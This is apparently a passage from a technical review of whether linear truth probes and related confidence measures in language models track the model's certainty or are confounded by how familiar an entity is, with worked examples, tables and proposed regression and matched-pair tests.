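A familiarity signal could still help determine whether a model is certain enough to answer. Brzezinka reports that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found support for this using sparse autoencoders. They identified features that respond to known or unknown entities at the entity's token, and changing these features made the model more or less likely to refuse. The features also influenced the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity, and they worked across several types of entity.

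Brzezinka ran a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models tested for refusals that ever declined to answer. The familiarity direction was the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Brzezinka added multiples of this direction to the model's activations at one layer while it answered.

| Athletes | Refusals, no change | Pushed towards "familiar" | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
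|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The push towards "familiar" was about 13% of a typical activation's length, and the push towards "unfamiliar" was about 39%. Pushes of the same length in random directions never produced a refusal and turned the answers into nonsense, so the result does not come merely from disturbing the model.

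This is the best evidence so far that familiarity and certainty are connected inside a model. Pushing activations towards "familiar" made the model commit to an answer, much as greater certainty would. But the model had gained no new information, and it invented fluent biographies of athletes who do not exist. If we call its new state certainty, then familiarity alone can produce certainty.

The experiment covers only one model and one kind of entity, and Brzezinka changed the activations at every token, which may be a broader change than the model's own familiarity signal makes. The direction could also include related features, such as popularity or the form of a name. A familiarity signal doesn't necessarily affect behaviour, either. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented entities, and never refused.

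### What would connect familiarity to a truth score

Brzezinka's probes read the end of a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", which is neither true nor false, so none of them measures truth. Strong familiarity signals elsewhere in a model do not show that familiarity changes the score of "Robert Lewandowski is a footballer." along a truth direction.

A simple check would be to calculate the cosine between a familiarity direction and a truth direction, using activations from the same layer and token. Brzezinka compared the familiarity direction with a refusal direction from a later layer and found a cosine of −0.14. This is small, but about nine times the typical size for random directions in that many dimensions. Even a cosine this small between familiarity and truth could matter, because famous and obscure entities are far apart along the familiarity direction.

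Steering could show whether the model's later computation links familiarity to the truth score. A researcher could add the familiarity direction to the activations of statements and measure the truth score in a later layer. Measuring it in the same layer would be pointless, because the change would equal the length of the added vector times the length of the probe vector times the cosine between them. The researcher should also record the model's own judgment of each statement, in case steering changes its certainty.

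The most direct test would be a regression of truth scores on frequency, with true and false statements about every entity:

score = a + b·y + c·F + d·y·F

Here y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and F is the logarithm of how often the entity appears in the training text, centred on zero. The coefficient c measures the additive shift, and d measures the multiplicative scaling. In the theory section's example, F is 1 for Paris and −1 for Tiztoutine, and b is 1.5 in both columns. The shift column has c = 1 and d = 0, and the scaling column has c = 0 and d = 1. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which familiarity should move only false statements, would give c = −d.

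None of the studies discussed here reports such a regression for a truth probe, so the claim that famous entities get larger truth scores is plausible but untested. A clear result for c would be evidence against reading the score as certainty. Interpreting a positive d would, as before, require evidence from outside the probe.

### Frequency of entities and frequency of facts

The regression also needs a measure of how often the training data mentions the fact, not just the entity, because a model may have read about Obama millions of times but never about his shoe size. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same stretch of training text. They did this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and for GPT-J.

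They were studying linear maps between activations, not truth directions. For each of 24 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, they approximated the model's computation as

o ≈ W·s + b

where s is the activation at the subject and o is the activation from which the model predicts the answer. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, they might edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model predicted "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of successful edits shows how well a linear map describes the relation.

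This share correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. These thresholds held both early in training and at the end.

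If truth directions behave similarly, a linear probe would more easily read facts that a model has seen often. In one exception, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but edits for this relation succeeded only 44% of the time, and the star and constellation names had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently knew many of these facts in a form that a linear map captured poorly. A linear truth probe could likewise give small scores to rare facts that the model knows well.

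Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict how often a term appeared in the training text. Using measures of how well the linear maps worked, they predicted the frequency of objects to within a factor of ten in about 70% of cases. Predictions based on the probability of the right answer and the model's accuracy were only slightly better than the baselines. So the activations seem to contain information about frequency that is not simply the model's confidence in its answer. The study compared whole relations rather than the scores of individual statements, so it is an open question whether truth directions also contain this information.

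### Statements about things that do not exist

Invented names are the extreme case of unfamiliarity. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is neither true nor false, because neither place exists, but a probe that classifies statements only as true or false must still give it a score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that such probes wrongly assume that a model treats as false whatever it does not treat as true. In their account, a model treats a statement as true only if its knowledge gives the statement enough support, and as false only if its knowledge gives the opposite enough support. All other statements fall into a third category, "neither".

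A hypothetical example shows how the third category can distort a two-way score. Suppose true statements about well-known places have centred activations near (3, 0), false ones near (−3, 0), and statements about invented places near (1.5, 4). A truth probe along (1, 0) gives the statements about invented places a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, as if the model were fairly sure they were true. The probe ignores the second coordinate, on which these statements differ from both other groups.

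Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a three-way probe called sAwMIL, which uses every token of a statement and gives separate probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". In tests on 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" distinct from those for truth and falsehood. They also found that the signals for truth and falsehood are not always symmetric, so a score of −3 may not indicate the same strength of judgment as a score of 3.

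Their argument applies to obscure facts as well as invented ones. If a model has never learned where Tiztoutine is, it has no judgment for a probe to detect, yet the probe's training data still label a correct statement about the location "true". The probe has to fit that label using something else, such as the form of the sentence. sAwMIL is designed to avoid this by selecting the examples with the strongest support before it fits its boundary.

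*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares invented statements with fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Neither kind is literally true, but a model has probably read about Bikini Bottom, the home of a cartoon character. The researchers matched some invented statements to real claims by their letter patterns, and matched others to fictional claims in the same way.

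They placed 100 of these statements before a true one and asked models whether the true one was "true", "false" or "neither". The table shows how often models stopped calling it true, with the median for 21 models.

| Statements placed first | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with the letter patterns of real claims | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with the letter patterns of fictional claims | 53% | 67% |
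| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, but true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar context disrupted the models' judgments more than familiar context did. But this result concerns the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the statement being judged. The disruption might also be reasonable, because 100 statements about places that do not exist are some evidence that the next statement is about one too.

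In a parallel test, Dies and colleagues relabelled the invented or fictional statements as true, retrained a sAwMIL probe, and checked which real truths it no longer classified as true. The classification changed for fewer than 2% of the city statements and fewer than 8% of the word definitions. The activations stayed the same, so these changes show only that the probe's boundary moved, not that the model became less sure.

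The statements that did change are more informative about magnitude, because a small movement of the boundary affects the statements closest to it. For 15 of the 21 models, the researchers found that rare concepts such as "ptomaine" and "nard" were a recurring theme among the true statements that models or probes stopped classifying as true. This suggests that true statements about obscure things may have smaller scores, but the evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory and another language model proposed the themes.

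Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the probability of a statement's object, such as the country in a statement about a city. On average, true statements ranked as most familiar, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. But a true statement about Paris scores higher than a false one about the same city because "France" is a more probable ending than "Japan". Using this measure to correct truth scores for familiarity could therefore also remove some of the truth signal.

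### Whether familiarity acts through the length of activations

Familiar entities might get larger truth scores simply because their activations are longer. Cheang and colleagues measured activation length at the tokens of a person's name. In LLaMA's middle layers, activations averaged about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but were almost the same length for associated errors. They attribute the difference to popularity, citing earlier evidence that common entities produce longer activations.

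A 5% difference in length is too small to explain much, because a score before centring is proportional to length when the angle is fixed and would also change by only 5%. In the worked example, the Paris statement scored 12.5 before centring and the Tiztoutine statement 10, so length would explain the gap only if the Tiztoutine activation were 20% shorter than the Paris one. Small differences can matter more after centring, which subtracted 8.5 from every score. If the Tiztoutine activation were 5% shorter than in the example, its centred score would drop from 1.5 to 1, and its probability from 0.82 to 0.73.

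The measurement was also taken at the name, whereas most truth probes read the end of the statement. Models rescale activations before each processing step, so a shorter vector at the name does not necessarily produce a shorter one at the full stop. The name affects later tokens through attention, and Cheang and colleagues found that attention carried less information from the name to the last token in unassociated errors. This changed the direction of the last token's activation. At layer 25, the activations for unassociated errors had an average cosine of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors. Familiarity is therefore more likely to affect a probe's reading by changing the activation's direction than by changing its length.

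*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared linear probes trained on whole activations at the last token of the prompt, on those activations rescaled to the same length, and on their length alone. On TruthfulQA, accuracies across seven models were 58–86% with whole activations, 58–86% after rescaling, and 51–58% with length alone. The results for sentiment and toxicity were similar.

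An activation's length thus reveals little about whether an answer is true, but it could still change the size of the scores, especially in models where length varies widely. On TruthfulQA, the standard deviation of the length of the last token's activation was 5–9% of the average in the Llama and Qwen models but 51% in Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma, an activation one standard deviation longer than average would have an uncentred score about 50% larger at the same angle. Studies that compare the sizes of scores in such a model should check for this effect.

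A score based on the dot product can closely follow the length of the activation. Naihin and Stambler compared the features of a standard sparse autoencoder, which uses the dot product, with those of their cosine-based version. The standard features with no counterpart in the cosine-based version responded 22 times as often to the longest quarter of activations as to the shortest quarter.

Activation length varied far more for these features than it usually does for a truth probe. Autoencoders process tokens from every position in a text, and the first token often has an unusually long activation. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation length was 140% of the mean across all prompt tokens, but only 8% of the mean at the last token. A truth probe avoids most of this variation if it always reads the final full stop, but not if it reads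 different tokens in different statements.

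## Comparisons with accuracy and other measures of confidence

To test whether a probe's score measures certainty, researchers need a separate measure of certainty for comparison. They can ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or use P(True), the probability it gives that its own answer is true. They can also check how often the model is right, although a model can be certain and wrong.

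### Probes of statements and probes of answers

These comparisons use two kinds of probe, whose outputs mean different things. A statement probe reads a finished claim, such as "The city of Paris is in France." An own-answer probe reads a model's activations as it answers a question and predicts whether the answer is right. An output of 0.02 from a statement probe suggests that the model firmly rejects the claim, whereas the same output from an own-answer probe usually suggests that the model is guessing.

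Familiarity is therefore a more serious confound for own-answer probes. A probe that detected only how famous a subject is could predict fairly well which of a model's answers are right, much as page views did for Cheang and colleagues. But it would fail as a statement probe, because it could not tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". Probes that read a question together with an answer supplied by the researchers work much like statement probes.

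### Evidence that the scores carry certainty

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, on questions with one right and one wrong answer each. It compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the output of a linear probe on the question and answer together. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J.

| Dataset | Model's own probabilities | Probe | Weighted average of both |
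|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. When the probe and the model disagreed, at least one of them usually had low confidence. In many cases the model gave a wrong answer a high probability while the probe's output was near the middle of its range. Only CREAK had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Small scores marked doubtful answers, as expected if the score measures certainty.

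Liu and colleagues made each answer's probability proportional to e^score, which also removes one confound. Scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 5 and 3. A famous name in the question would therefore not affect the probabilities if it shifted both scores by the same amount.

The comparison favoured the probes, however, because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than those of a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though not on BoolQ. And if a model gives a wrong answer a high probability while the probe gives it a low one, the probe predicts correctness better, but it isn't obviously a better measure of the model's certainty.

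Bao and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained probes on simple statements and applied them to exam and trivia questions with answers attached. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best probe, a linear classifier with Platt scaling, was useful for ranking these answers and gave reasonably calibrated probabilities. They then used it to filter the model's own trivia answers, 55% of which were right. The probe scored 80% of the answers above 0.5, and 64% of those were right, which implies that about 20% of the rest were right. A low score was therefore strong evidence that an answer was wrong, but nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers still scored above 0.5.

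Better ranking did not always improve calibration. Worked examples in the prompt made logistic regression more accurate on SciQ and BoolQ but worsened its calibration, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfident outputs. Their negation results, mentioned earlier, are more encouraging. Probes trained on affirmative statements beat chance on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the direction comes from training.

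Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, went beyond correlations by damaging a model and checking whether its accuracy and a probe's confidence changed together. They used an own-answer probe that reads only the question and predicts what share of 32 sampled answers will be right. One of their experiments worked as follows:

1. Ask a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and record the probability of the right answer and the probe's output.
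2. Ask it again with the input vectors for the name set to zero.
3. Repeat the damaged run many times, each time restoring one internal activation from the normal run.
4. Check whether each restoration brings back the right answer and the probe's confidence in the same proportion.

For example, if the damage lowers the probe's output from 0.8 to 0.2 and a restoration raises it to 0.5, the probability of the right answer should also recover halfway. Across eight models, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in that probability for most questions. Teplica and colleagues also switched off single layers. The probe's output then predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though it explained a median of only 33% of the variation.

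Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model uses largely the same parts to answer a question and to represent its confidence. This makes it unlikely that the probe tracks something irrelevant to the answer, but it could still track familiarity, because setting a name to zero removes both the model's ability to recognise it and the facts attached to it. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the right answer, also "Google", less likely than it was before the restoration. They suggest that the model may have a mechanism that stops it from copying words from the question. The restoration experiment also excluded questions on which the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, which removed most confident errors.

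*The Confidence Manifold* compares probes on supplied answers with P(True). On three ordinary datasets, Qwen2-7B's P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, and a classifier based on its activations had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. We would expect two such different methods to do about equally well if both drew on the model's certainty. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, however, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the classifier stayed at 0.93.

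According to the paper, the model confidently accepts many of the misconceptions, so P(True) reflects what it believes rather than what is true. If so, the probe's success on TruthfulQA is evidence against treating its score as a measure of certainty, because the probe gives low scores to claims that the model seems to believe firmly. Alternatively, the model may judge the claims correctly but not express that judgment in its output. There is some evidence for this, as pushing activations along the probe's direction lowered Qwen2-7B's error rate from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other.

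The probe could also be using cues specific to TruthfulQA, such as the negations found in the text audits. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models.

### Where the probabilities fail

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* contains some of the best calibration results for any probe. The researchers trained an own-answer probe on TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The probe reads the activation after the model has finished reasoning and just before it writes its answer. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

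| Questions | Answers that were right | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's accuracy differed greatly between these datasets, and the probe's probabilities were lower where accuracy was lower. But on MATH-500, the mathematics problems from the first section, the probe's AUROC was still 0.864 while its calibration error was 0.398. The model was right 94% of the time, so if the probe's outputs were too low throughout, they averaged only about 0.55. Someone who read them as certainty would have thought the model was close to guessing.

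The probe also mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948 for all answers together, but 0.743 for right and wrong answers to the same question. Over all four datasets, the AUROC within questions was 0.650. The probe does detect more than how well known a question's subject is, because a score that measured only that would be the same for every answer to a question and would get 0.5 within questions.

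In another experiment, the researchers trained a probe on multiple-choice questions and then asked each test question with its options in four orders. The overall calibration error was only 0.030, but the errors in some groups were large.

| The model's answers | Share right | Average probe output |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer in every order | 99% | 0.91 |
| Different answers in different orders | 42% | 0.57 |
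| The same wrong answer in every order | 4% | 0.67 |

The probe fails to detect errors in the last group, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It does better as a measure of certainty, since a model that repeats an answer seems sure of it. But the probe's outputs were much lower for consistent wrong answers than for consistent right ones, so they don't depend on consistency alone.

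*Not One Belief* shows that measures that seem interchangeable can diverge. The study fitted an own-answer probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and did not refit it after a user replied. In one test, the user called the answer wrong and proposed a plausible but incorrect alternative. The table shows each measure before and after that message.

| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
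|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Before the message, three of the four measures ranked answers equally well. Afterwards, only P(True) still ranked them that well. The study attributes this to the probe following the answer the model keeps. When the user supplied the right answer, the probe's output rose by 0.64 on average for errors that the model corrected, but also by 0.27 for errors that it repeated.

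The model may have become more certain of the errors it repeated, in which case the output of a probe that measured certainty should rise. P(True) provides little evidence of this, since it barely changed after a simple request to answer again. After such a request, the probe's output for repeated errors on questions left out of its training rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

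### How familiarity can produce good calibration

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about famous places and 30 of 100 about obscure ones. A score that gives 0.9 to every answer about a famous place and 0.3 to every answer about an obscure one has a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC is 0.81, because most right answers concern famous places and most wrong ones concern obscure places. But the score depends only on whether the place is famous, so it would be the same for a firmly held answer and a wild guess about the same town.

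Ordinary training encourages such a score. Logistic regression with no penalty reaches its best fit when

Σ(y − p)x = 0

for every number x in the activation, and for a constant x of 1. Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probe's output. On the training data, the average output then equals the share of right answers, both overall and in any group that a linear function of the activation picks out. If fame is such a group, the probe will match the average accuracy for famous and obscure places, if necessary by using fame itself as a predictor.

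A probe can also be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong within each group, as in this invented example with only two possible outputs.

| Probe's output | Famous places | Obscure places | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 225 of 300 right (75%) | 95 of 100 right (95%) | 320 of 400 right (80%) |
| 0.4 | 25 of 100 right (25%) | 135 of 300 right (45%) | 160 of 400 right (40%) |

The overall calibration error is zero, but the outputs are too high for every group of answers about famous places and too low for every group about obscure ones. As the theory section explained, recalibrating with a single curve cannot fix this.

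*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examined models' own confidence on multiple-choice questions, rather than distance along a truth direction. The researchers grouped the answers of 22 models by how popular the chosen option was. Confidence stayed high in every group, but accuracy fell sharply when the models chose highly popular options.

Calibration error can also make an uninformative measure look good. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It has three parts:

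Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies between bins, so larger is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. A forecaster who always gives that overall share has perfect reliability and no resolution.

The table covers 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models. This probe uses only the question and, unlike the others in this section, was trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree.

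| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error, but it had the best Brier score because it separated right answers from wrong ones best. Stated confidence was well calibrated largely because it stayed near the average accuracy.

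Correlations between measures can mislead in a similar way. When Ghosh and colleagues combined the results for all their models and datasets, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.09. It rose to 0.83 after they calibrated both measures separately for each combination of model and dataset, mostly because some combinations were harder than others. At the earliest layer where the probe worked, a classifier given only the questions' words also matched or beat it in 9 of 11 factual comparisons. A convincing test therefore has to compare statements within a dataset and account for their wording.

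### A regression that separates the explanations

One such test is a regression of a statement probe's scores on a measure of certainty and all the suspected confounds at once. It could work as follows:

1. Fix a probe and its boundary using other statements.
2. Ask the model 32 times whether each new statement is true, and record the share of its judgments that are right (A).
3. Record the logarithm of the entity's page views (F), the number of tokens (L), whether the statement contains "not" (N) and whether it appears in a chat template (T).
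4. Fit the equation below twice, once to the true statements and once to the false ones.

score = a + b·A + c·F + d·L + e·N + g·T

A model that is always right about a false statement always calls it false. So if the score measured only certainty, b would be positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and c, d, e and g would be zero. A confound's coefficients have the same sign in both regressions if it shifts scores, and opposite signs if it scales them.

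The following coefficients are invented. A plain, affirmative statement of average length and popularity, which the model judges correctly 90% of the time, scores 2.6 if true and −2.6 if false.

| Change | Effect on true statements | Effect on false statements | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more judgments right | +0.4 | −0.4 | Consistent with certainty |
| Ten times as many page views | +0.5 | +0.3 | Mostly a shift |
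| One more token | −0.02 | −0.02 | Shift |
| Adding "not" | −1.5 | +1.5 | Towards the boundary |
| Chat template | −2 | −2 | Shift |

Suppose the model judges the Paris statement correctly every time, and Paris has 100 times the average page views. The score is then 2.6 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 4. Now suppose the model judges the Tiztoutine statement correctly 90% of the time, Tiztoutine has a hundredth of the average page views, and the statement is five tokens longer. The score is then 2.6 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.5.

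These are the scores from the first worked example, where the sigmoid gave 0.98 and 0.82. Page views account for 2.0 points of the 2.5-point gap, accuracy for 0.4 and length for 0.1. Subtracting the effects of page views and length leaves scores of 3.0 and 2.6, or probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93. Most of the apparent difference in confidence would then have come from familiarity.

Repeated sampling is an imprecise measure when a model is nearly certain. A model with a 99% chance of judging a statement correctly will get all 32 judgments right 72% of the time, so sampling can hardly distinguish it from a model with a 99.99% chance. For well-known facts, the log-odds of the model's "true" and "false" answers would be a better measure, because they can still vary when all the sampled judgments are the same.

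Accuracy is also a poor measure of certainty for own-answer probes. If none of a model's sampled answers is right, the model could be guessing differently each time, or it could be certain of one wrong answer and repeat it. A regression for an own-answer probe would need to include both how often the answers agree and how often they are right.

### Familiarity as a confound or a cause

Subtracting the part of the score that page views predict, without measuring certainty, can remove real certainty, because seeing a fact more often may make a model surer of it. The table gives two possible explanations for the scores in the theory section's example, where the statements about Paris and Tiztoutine scored 2.5 and 0.5.

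| | Score | Certainty if fame only shifts the score | Certainty if fame makes the model surer | Score after subtracting the effect of fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Tiztoutine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The subtraction gives the right answer under the first explanation, but under the second it removes a real difference of 2 points. Scores and page views alone cannot show which explanation is right.

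Including a measure of certainty in the regression solves this problem only if the measure is accurate. Suppose a score equals certainty exactly, and certainty is the sum of familiarity and some unrelated influence. If familiarity, the other influence and the error in measuring certainty all have a variance of 1, the regression gives

score = 0.5 × measured certainty + 0.5 × familiarity

Familiarity can seem to have its own effect on the score even if it acts entirely through certainty. Measures of certainty are imperfect, and familiarity helps to predict the certainty they miss. A positive coefficient for page views is therefore weak evidence of a confound unless researchers have measured certainty well, for example with several methods that make different errors.

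Matched pairs make the comparison less dependent on a regression equation. One kind of pair keeps familiarity nearly fixed and varies certainty. For example, "Morocco has more people than Portugal" and "Morocco has more people than Peru" are both true, their wording is almost identical, and all three countries are well known. But Peru's population is much closer to Morocco's, so a model should be less sure of the second statement. If the model's judgments confirm this but the two statements get the same score, the score doesn't reflect the difference in certainty.

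The other kind of pair varies familiarity and keeps certainty fixed. It uses a famous town and an obscure one that the model places in the right country equally often and equally confidently. The average scores below are what the invented regression would give for true statements about places with 100 times the average page views and places with a hundredth of the average.

| | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
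|---|---|---|
| Famous places | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Obscure places | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Scores are 1.4 points higher in the left-hand column, where the model is more certain, than in the right-hand column. They are 2.0 points higher in the upper row, where the places are more familiar, than in the lower row. A less certain claim about a famous place therefore scores higher than a more certain claim about an obscure one. As before, each pair also needs matching false statements to distinguish a shift in scores from a scaling of them.

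Obscure and famous towns matched on how often the model answers correctly can still differ in certainty. If an obscure town is chosen because the model answers correctly in 95% of samples, the true rate is probably lower, since the sample may have been lucky. If a famous town is chosen for a low rate, its true rate is probably higher. The resulting difference in certainty would look like an effect of familiarity. Researchers can guard against this by matching on half of the sampled answers and checking the match on the other half. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* splits its samples in a similar way when it compares the probe with accuracy over repeated answers.

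### Training data that break the link

Researchers can also change what the probe learns from. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for a similar problem. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe trained to detect good grammar might detect probability instead. They trained difference-of-means probes on 25 models in three ways:

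- with sentences chosen regardless of probability
- with grammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the least probable fifth
- with grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth

With the third set, average accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. The probes should have failed on these sentences if they had mainly followed probability. Li and Kim conclude that the probes detect grammaticality and not just probability.

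The same design would work for truth and familiarity. One probe would learn from famous truths and obscure falsehoods, another from obscure truths and famous falsehoods, and a third from a balanced mixture. But accuracy would not be enough to test magnitude, as the four activations from the theory section show. They were (2.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) for the truths about Paris and Tiztoutine, and (−0.5, 1) and (−2.5, −1) for the corresponding falsehoods.

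| Training statements | Direction | Paris, true | Tiztoutine, true | Paris, false | Tiztoutine, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous truths, obscure falsehoods | (5, 2) | 14.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −14.5 |
| All four | (3, 0) | 7.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Obscure truths, famous falsehoods | (1, −2) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

How much higher one statement scores than another depends on the probe, even though all three probes classify every statement correctly and familiarity would therefore seem harmless by Li and Kim's criterion. The true statement about Paris scores 29 times as high as the one about Tiztoutine with the first probe, 5 times as high with the second and a fifth as high with the third. The model's certainty is the same in every row, so at most one of these ratios could be right.

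Researchers would therefore have to set the boundaries of the three probes with the same balanced data, rescale their scores to a common spread, and compare them on the same held-out statements. If the score gap between famous and obscure places changed with the training set, familiarity would be affecting the probes' scores by different amounts. If the gap stayed the same, it could reflect certainty, or a familiarity effect that lies along the truth direction and that no choice of training statements can remove.
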